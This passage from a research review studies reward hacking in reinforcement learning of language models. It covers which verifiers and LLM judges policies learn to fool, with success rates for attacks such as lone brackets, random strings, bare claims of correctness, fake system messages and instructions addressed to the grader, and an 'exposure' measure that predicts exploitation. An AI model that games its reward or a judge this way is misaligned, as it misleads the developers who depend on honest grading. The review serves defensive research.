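Liu and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues both used language models as gold judges, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit theirs. Mathematics allows a more reliable check because many problems have a known final answer. A program can extract the final answer from a response, simplify it, and compare it with the reference. A refusal that cites an invented rule would always fail this check.

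These programs, called rule-based checkers, tend to make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. If the reference is π/4 and the policy writes 45°, the checker may mark the answer wrong. Huang and colleagues measured the checkers' precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted). On answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, three common checkers had a precision of at least 99%, but their recall ranged from 78% to 95%, depending on the checker and the problem set.

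Recall was much lower on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions that extends to physics and finance. Hugging Face's checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers there. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports 96% precision and 63% recall for the same checker on another benchmark. A rule-based score therefore understates how good a policy is, but a policy can't easily inflate it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) also cites this contrast between rule-based checkers, which fail through brittle parsing, and language-model judges, which fail through reward hacking.

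To track quality during training, Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the gold standard. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and asked whether the two answers matched, which is a much easier task than grading an essay. On 1,000 ordinary examples, its answers agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

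GPT-4o can still be a poor judge of strange answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave it replies with no content, such as a stock opening phrase alone. On one set of school problems, it accepted the most successful of these replies 53.6% of the time. However, Huang and colleagues also tested their policies on standard mathematics benchmarks, which gave them a second check.

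### One verifier failed in training and three did not

Huang and colleagues wanted to recover the correct answers that the rules miss, so they put a language model behind the rule-based checker. An answer that passes the rules earns a reward of 1. If it fails, the language model gets to decide:

reward = max(rule-based verdict, language model's verdict), where each verdict is 0 or 1

In this hybrid, the language model can add rewards but never remove them. A response with no real answer always fails the rules, so its reward depends entirely on the language model. The rules keep good answers from being rejected but don't stop the language model from rewarding bad ones.

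The main hybrid used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier. On answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected, the model averaged 68% precision and 49% recall. Random guessing on these hard cases would reach only 17% precision. On all the answers to problems from DeepScaleR, the main training set, the hybrid had higher recall than the rules alone (96.8% versus 93.5%) and slightly lower precision (98.6% versus 99.5%).

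Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to verify better. They had it judge answers to 1,000 questions and trained it on the roughly 20,000 written judgments whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The new verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, averaged 73% precision and 62% recall on the rejected answers. In the hybrid, it reached 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall on DeepScaleR, almost the same as the untuned model.

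Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, using GRPO with no KL penalty and sampling eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts at every step. They also tried general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier that another team had fine-tuned. The first two columns below give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

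| Source of reward | Trained on DeepScaleR (%) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (%) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untuned model | 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the untuned reasoning model improved the policy by 2.3 points over the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. The gain is useful, though each setup was run only once.

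The fine-tuned verifier did worse, and its score of 55.6 doesn't reflect most of the decline because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the reward from this verifier jumped while GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In its reasoning for one example, the verifier treated a lone bracket as if it enclosed the reference answer and concluded that the two matched. The same verifier failed on the other two training sets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

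The two hybrids differed by 0.3 points of precision and 0.5 points of recall in the static test on DeepScaleR, but only one led to a collapse. A test set of ordinary answers contains few lone brackets, so it can't measure how a verifier handles them.

Huang and colleagues found no evidence of hacking in General-verifier's runs, even though it also writes out its reasoning and was fine-tuned. So neither feature is enough by itself to make a verifier exploitable within a few hundred steps.

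In another run on DeepScaleR, Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter verifier xVerify-3B-Ia in the hybrid. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every checkpoint they list, up to step 550, about 100 steps after the other run went wrong. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at the end.

The best checkpoints from the other DeepScaleR runs scored between 15.3% and 20.4% on the same competition. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the lead over the untuned verifier is about 0.4 of a problem. The run is good evidence that the policy didn't exploit xVerify in that time, but weak evidence that xVerify trains a better policy than the untuned reasoning model does.

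### Attacking the verifiers directly

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers without training a policy. They replaced the answers to 471 DeepScaleR problems with 13 kinds of worthless text, including stray symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. The success rate is the share of these answers that a verifier accepted, so it is a false-positive rate.

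| Verifier | Reasons first? | Fine-tuned as a verifier? | Average success rate of attacks (%) | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | No | 23.7 | Not tested |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Yes | 18.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | No | 12.3 | No |
| general-verifier | Yes | Yes | 7.7 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | No | 6.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | No | 2.2 | Not tested |
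| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | No | 1.2 | Not tested |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | No | Yes | 0.4 | No |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | No | Yes | 0.1 | Not tested |

The two versions of xVerify have the lowest rates. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives an attacker more to exploit, and that training on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant text. They conclude that developers should prefer verifiers like xVerify.

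The table also shows large differences among the verifiers that reason. The mathematics-specialized Qwen model accepted almost four times as many bad answers as the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The largest ordinary model accepted only 1.2%, close to xVerify's rate, although text that imitated a system message still succeeded 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues' claim that all generative verifiers are highly vulnerable is too strong.

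### Is xVerify really a classifier?

xVerify is a direct-answer judge that writes its verdict as text. Huang and colleagues call it a discriminative verifier, but that term usually means a classifier with its own output layer, which xVerify lacks. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ordinary instruction-tuned language models to judge answers. The model card for the smallest version, IAAR-Shanghai's *xVerify 0.5B I*, gives instructions for loading it as a text generator. Lyu and colleagues ran that version with a limit of 16 tokens and read its verdict from the word it wrote. Its success is therefore not evidence about scalar heads.

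The *Cooper* study includes a verifier with a true scalar head, VerifyRM, trained on about 58,700 answers labelled right or wrong. Hong, Yan and their colleagues kept updating the verifier while the policy trained, and report that this reduced reward hacking. That suggests a scalar head alone doesn't prevent exploitation.

The comparison between xVerify and the exploited verifier has another problem, because they differ in much more than whether they reason.

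| | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | xVerify-3B-Ia |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Output | Reasoning, then a verdict | A verdict alone |
| Training examples | About 20,000 | 43,204 |
| Source of the answers judged | One model, on 1,000 mathematics questions | 15 models, on mathematics, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions |
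| Source of the labels | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with human checks of difficult cases |

Size probably doesn't explain the difference. The smallest xVerify has a third as many parameters as R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and accepted even fewer bad answers than the 3-billion-parameter version. It also starts from a Qwen model instead of a Llama one, so the base family is unlikely to explain the difference either. The training data is a more plausible explanation. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected answers from weak and strong models, reworded the final answers in more than 1,000 ways, and told annotators to mark a response wrong if it never settled on a clear answer. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was trained on judgments of one capable model's answers, which probably included very little nonsense.

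Training data can have an effect this large even when the verifier's form stays the same. Zhao and colleagues compared three verifiers built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all giving only a yes-or-no verdict. The untuned model accepted contentless replies 12.6% of the time on average. A version trained on 160,000 labelled answers accepted 1.1%. Adding 20,000 examples, each a solution's opening sentence labelled as wrong, reduced the rate to 0.1%.

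Zhao and colleagues also varied the verifier's form while keeping the model fixed, by asking two untuned models to reason first and taking a majority vote over five judgments. The 7-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, while the 72-billion-parameter model's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, which would still be disastrous in training.

Verifiers that give a verdict directly can also be exploited. Zhao and colleagues discovered these flaws when they trained a policy against the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it eventually wrote only the opening phrases expected before a solution. Liu and colleagues' policies likewise exploited every direct-answer judge.

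The comparison between R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and its untuned base model is also confounded, because Huang and colleagues included the question in the prompts for their fine-tuned verifiers but not for the untuned ones. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, leaving out the question cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Some of the fragility that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning could therefore come from including the question. That can't explain xVerify's low rates, though, because its prompt also includes the question.

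Contrary to Huang and colleagues, ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) says that detailed reasoning makes a verifier harder to hack. The company built one verifier that reasons and one that doesn't, and they were 99.3% and 82.7% accurate on the same test. But the test measured static accuracy, which failed to predict what happened to R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

### Why some flaws go unexploited

The untuned DeepSeek model accepted 12.3% of the bad answers in the direct attack, but the policy trained against it never took advantage. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the flaws. Lyu and colleagues, at Columbia University, made this idea measurable. A policy can't learn a trick that it never tries, so the verifier's false-positive rate tells only half the story. They define the exposure of a pattern, meaning a kind of worthless answer, as

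exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of responses the policy writes per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts the pattern. Exposure is the average number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. It claims in 2% of them that an advanced analysis has confirmed the answer, and the verifier accepts this claim 61% of the time. In another 1%, it refers vaguely to a proof, which the verifier accepts 90% of the time. The exposures are

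256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1

256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3

Based on exposure, we would expect the policy to exploit the claim of advanced analysis, because it tries this twice as often as the vague proof. Based on the verifier alone, we would expect it to exploit the vague proof.

Lyu and colleagues ran this test twice. They put the two patterns into a policy's fine-tuning data at 2% and 1%, then measured how often the policy produced them. The exposures were 3.3 and 1.4 in one run and 3.4 and 0.9 in the other. Both policies exploited the claim of advanced analysis first, at steps 60 and 50.

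### Thirty-six runs against seven judges

The main experiment used 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. A language-model judge supplied the only reward. The gold reference was a rule-based checker that the policy never trained on, and it agreed with a blind human audit on 195 of 200 responses.

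Without intervention, the policy almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each pattern. They rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every dose. This separates how often the policy writes a pattern from how readily a judge accepts it.

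Four judges were each used in six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three other judges, which had not been used to set up the method, were each used in three runs on hard problems to test whether it carried over to them. Three control runs used a policy with no planted patterns, bringing the total to 36 runs. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that showed the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

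This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how often each score, recorded before training, gave its highest rank to the pattern that the policy exploited first. The last column uses only the 24 runs with the four main judges. It gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Score | First exploited pattern ranked highest | Exploited ranked above unexploited |
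|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of writing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most readily nor the one the policy wrote most often, but exposure still ranked it first. The last column shows that exposure has a smaller advantage over the judge's false-positive rate. That rate is already a good indicator of which patterns are dangerous, and what the policy tends to write mainly helps identify which of them it will exploit first.

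Lyu and colleagues had scored judges with lower static accuracy as more vulnerable, but this ordering was wrong more often than right. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in all three runs and its untuned base model in only one of three, although the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone bracket as correct on 63% of problems, while the base model did so on 13%. As in the earlier study, only the fine-tuned verifier saw the question.

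Lyu and colleagues then tested the method on new runs, recording every prediction in advance. In six of these runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which pattern would be exploited first. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

In four other runs, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure gave the correct prediction in three of them, while the false-positive rate alone gave it in none. In the fourth, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted pattern and 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the pattern had hardly any advantage over an ordinary attempt.

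Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts. In each main run, exploitation of the first pattern began at a step close to 281 divided by that pattern's exposure, so doubling the exposure about halves the number of steps before exploitation. When the claim of advanced analysis had an exposure of 3.3, the fitted formula predicted step 82, and exploitation began at step 60. In all six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the formula's central estimate but within its 90% range.

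Auditing a verifier before training has also worked outside mathematics. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain access-control decisions, where a program can compute exactly which facts mattered. Measurements of the verifier and a short pilot run together predicted which runs would end in hacking.

### What exposure says about xVerify

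No policy exploited xVerify-0.5B-I in any of its six runs, because the verifier accepted each planted answer on at most 0.4% of problems. Even a policy that wrote only one of these patterns would earn at most about 1 reward per step (256 × 0.004). In the main runs, no pattern took hold at an exposure below 1.92.

This account doesn't depend on whether a judge reasons. Lyu and colleagues audited two newer general-purpose models from the same family, using the same prompt, the same one-digit verdict and the thinking mode switched off. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted a lone bracket, and it accepted no other pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against Qwen3.8-27B because they expected too little exploitation to measure.

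### Hard prompts make a trick worth learning

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved in one or two of eight attempts before training, and never on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, and in seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems.

The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains much of this. With eight responses in a group and a share q of them accepted, each accepted response receives an advantage of

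√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Under GRPO, an accepted response gets an advantage of about 2.5 if the judge accepts only one response out of eight, and about 0.54 if it accepts six. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, several correct solutions are also rewarded, which makes its advantage smaller. Across the early steps of training, these wrongly accepted answers received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

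For a trick to spread, the judge must also accept it more often than the average response. Vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems, so a pattern they accepted 61% of the time gave the policy no advantage. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 but never spread. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

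The same comparison with the average explains why a policy sometimes switches from one trick to another. In three of the four runs designed to compare exposure with the false-positive rate, a second trick later replaced the first, and the judge accepted the second more often each time. Once most answers in a group use the first trick, an answer accepted 90% of the time has an advantage over one accepted 61% of the time. Exposure predicts which flaw a policy finds first, but over a long run the flaw with the highest false-positive rate may matter more, provided the policy still tries it occasionally.

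### How far the prediction reaches

The three control policies, which had no planted patterns, showed no exploitation within 300 steps, even against the most vulnerable judge. This is only mildly reassuring, because each run produced just 76,800 responses. The policy that exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in the experiment by Huang and colleagues also had no planted patterns, but it had written about 3.7 million responses by step 450. A rare answer is far more likely to appear at least once in that many attempts. However, the threshold of 1.92 probably wouldn't carry over, because each reward counts for less in a larger batch.

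Planting may also have made the policies behave unnaturally. In the main runs, worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The six runs with two patterns used a much smaller share, which makes their agreement with the predictions more persuasive. All the evidence comes from one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it.

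Exposure also requires a list of patterns to check. For mathematics with a reference answer, this list can be fairly short, because most known tricks are crude and a detector can recognize them. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b were much more elaborate, and an audit of known tricks before training would probably have missed them.

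## How much of the difference comes from judge strength, training data and regularization?

A stronger judge, better judge training, or a penalty on the policy can each turn a failed run into a useful one without changing the form of the reward model. The amount of preference data seems to matter less, since doubling it brings only about a tenth of the improvement from a 500-fold increase. A gap between reasoning and direct-answer judges is therefore weak evidence about reasoning unless the study holds these factors equal.

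### Judges that all answer in one token

Wang varied the judge's strength while keeping its form fixed. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judges were eight general-purpose chat models with no extra training. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" in a single token. Wang computed the reward from the probabilities of those two words, and ran 12 pairings of policy and judge, all with GRPO and no KL penalty.

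Some of these judges accept many wrong answers before training even begins, so a raw error rate would mix old mistakes with new ones. For each pairing, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and kept it fixed. If FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers above the threshold at the start, and FPR is the share later on, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

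The value h is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the smaller policy, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so h is 0.31/0.84, or about 0.37.

The table covers the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. Discrimination is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

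| Judge | Discrimination at the start | Plateau of the fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.374 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.834 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.673 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.989 | 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.853 | 21 |

In every family, the policy fooled the larger judge less thoroughly. Across all 12 pairings, the Spearman correlation between discrimination and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that better discrimination always went with a lower plateau.)

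Size and discrimination leave a lot unexplained, though. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters plateaued at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B discriminated equally well at the start but ended at 0.82 and 0.67. The large Qwen judge was the hardest of the three to fool, although we might have expected it to be the easiest, because the policies were also Qwen models and judges tend to penalize mistakes like their own less.

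Static accuracy predicted exploitation poorly in Lyu and colleagues' work, but a static measure predicted it fairly well in Wang's experiment. The type of exploit probably explains the difference. An ordinary test set contains hardly any of the worthless answers that Lyu and colleagues planted, whereas Wang's policies won points with fluent solutions containing an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the solution. The starting policy already wrote answers like this, so a test on that policy's answers covered the weakness. Wang cautions that the result applies only to judges without special training.

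### Exploitation without an early improvement

Quality hardly rose at all, whereas in the usual pattern of overoptimization it rises before it falls. No pairing improved held-out accuracy by more than four percentage points on average over its seeds, and even that overstates the gain, because each figure is the best of 20 or more evaluations. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25% while the share of its held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%.

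A flat curve could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to improve the policy. To check, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its flat curve was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges.

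The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers from the start, which left little room for an early rise. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, exposure was high from the first step, and the policy could be rewarded for plausible errors immediately.

The shape of the curve also depended on which answers Wang scored. The held-out test used the policy's most likely answer to each problem. Accuracy on the randomly sampled answers from training did rise and then fall in 11 of the 12 pairings. With Qwen2.5-3B, the smaller policy's sampled answers went from 24% correct to 39% by step 40. But in the four pairings Wang checked, most of this early gain came from the policy giving its most likely answer more consistently, which doesn't require learning any mathematics. The same happened under the reward for correct answers. A gold curve drawn from training samples would have looked like ordinary overoptimization,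 even though its peak mostly reflected less random sampling.

Wang also asked whether the judge's own strength matters or only its lead over the policy. Qwen2.5-3B is 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, and Qwen2.5-7B is 4.9 times the size of the larger one. The 3B judge had the larger lead, but its fooled fraction passed 0.3 after about 17 steps, against 45 for the 7B judge, and plateaued twice as high. This favours the judge's own strength, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

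### A stronger verifier for the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did find the usual rise and fall in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, such as facts that a good answer should mention. A verifier marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

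Within each subject, the runs differed only in the verifier, which was either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the gold reference. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in each subject.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points when larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were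 trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

They also scored the medical policies on HealthBench, an external benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The stronger verifier thus raised the peak, delayed it and almost removed the fall, though each configuration had only one training run.

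The difference between the two verifiers may not be purely an effect of strength, because the comparison also changes reasoning. Both had to write an explanation for each criterion before giving a verdict, but gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it starts its answer, and GPT-4o-mini is not. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but both made nearly the same types of mistake, which suggests that the difference is more of degree than of kind. A common mistake was to accept a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one.

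The panel is also an imperfect gold reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts, using a score that averages performance on passed and failed criteria. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. By this test, the panel was no better than gpt-oss-120b, the strong training verifier, so some of the criteria the panel rejected may have been met.

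With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the starting policy on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little of it penalized errors or padding.

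Across the main runs, the overall quality rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell by 2.26 points in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The better verifier clearly limited the decline, but whether training with it improved the policy at all depends on the choice of gold reference. HealthBench is also a rubric benchmark, so it probably shares the preference for complete answers.

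### Equal accuracy and opposite results

The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B score almost the same on standard benchmarks. Both write a rationale before choosing the better of two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on a third test.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with PPO against each of two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had nearly identical accuracy. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise, and any answer much longer than the reference also got −1. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation, while the one trained with the larger RRM-32B collapsed.

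Lai and colleagues think the difference came from the judges' reasons for their verdicts. They had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each rationale named the factors that decided the matter in a reference explanation. Among correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, the rationale missed those factors for 59.0% of RRM-32B's verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. In an illustrative example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but it does so because the reply has bullet points, so a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write bullet points.

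They also correlated two static measures with the average benchmark score of the trained policies. The correlation was 0.37 for plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 for the share of verdicts with both the right choice and a sound rationale. These numbers seem to depend heavily on the one collapsed run, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the other six reward models they list gives about 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts results better, but plain accuracy is also a good predictor, at least among related judges that don't fail outright.

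The six related judges provide a cleaner test. Lai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges on the same comparisons. One version earned a reward for any correct verdict, the other only if its rationale also matched the reference explanation. The table gives each policy's average score on eight benchmarks after training against one of these judges. Before this training, the policy scored 53.9.

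| Judge's training | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Reward for the verdict | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the rationale | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Rewarding the verdict alone barely changed the usefulness of either judge. Rewarding the rationale as well added 2.1 and 2.3 points, about as much as moving from the 8-billion-parameter judge to the 14-billion-parameter one with the same training. The reference explanations came mostly from Gemini 3 Pro, so the better judges also had a stronger teacher. These results agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning judges failed without distillation. In both studies, what the judge learned about reasons mattered a great deal, though this table includes only judges that reason.

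### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved a reward model but gave no formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and true scalar heads, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each one for best-of-n selection with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. The gain over an unselected answer followed

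peak gain ≈ a + b √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation. A curve in log M did almost as well (99.0%), whereas one in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M only 57.1%.

The square root of a logarithm comes from a simple model of selection. Suppose that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p might suit any given prompt. At best, then, the data allows a policy to pick the top answer from about 2pM candidates, and the highest of m normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average. Staying within a KL divergence of K sets a second limit, σ√(2K). The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two:

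gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Further optimization therefore can't help beyond a KL divergence of about log(2pM), because the data provides no further information. Ten times as much data raises that limit by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, where KL divergence is close to log n − 1, ten times the data allows roughly ten times as many samples before reaching the limit.

When two reward models are trained on different amounts of data, the fitted formula gives a rough idea of the advantage, even without the constants. As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 comparisons raises it by 0.11, about a tenth of that range, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about a third of the range. So doubling the data gives a small advantage, but a tenfold difference could easily produce a visible gap.

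Training data is one possible confound in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, whose low-effort judge was trained on 125,000 examples and high-effort judge on 164,000. By the formula, that difference would account for only 4% of the range, far too little to explain why policies exploited the low-effort judge more. The formula comes from scalar models and may not hold for reasoning judges, but it would have to be badly wrong to change that conclusion.

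Another limit is that Aouad and colleagues increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covers two prompts and their largest covers 1,000. The benefit may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. When they made the labels noisy by changing about a third of them, the formula still fitted well (95.1% for the smallest proxy), although log M then did slightly better. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the proxies never scored the unfamiliar text that a changing policy produces.

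### Restraining the policy

Regularization restricts the policy without changing the reward model. The standard method, a KL penalty, failed completely when Liu and colleagues tried weights up to 0.1 against their largest direct-answer judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) had more success with both a KL penalty and an alternative.

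Their alternative penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the expected reward responds to small changes in the policy. They reason that a judge's errors often form narrow peaks. For example, a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with a particular arrangement of tags and none to a nearly identical one. Real quality seldom changes so abruptly, so a steep slope suggests that the reward is unreliable. At each update, the method computes the gradient, shifts the policy slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to find a direction in which the gradient shrinks.

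Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge. The judge received the correct answer, wrote a one-sentence assessment, and gave a score from 1 to 5. They repeated the training with a rule-based checker instead of the judge. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems.

| Restraint on the policy | 0.5B policy, judge (%) | 1.5B policy, judge (%) | 0.5B policy, rules (%) | 1.5B policy, rules (%) |
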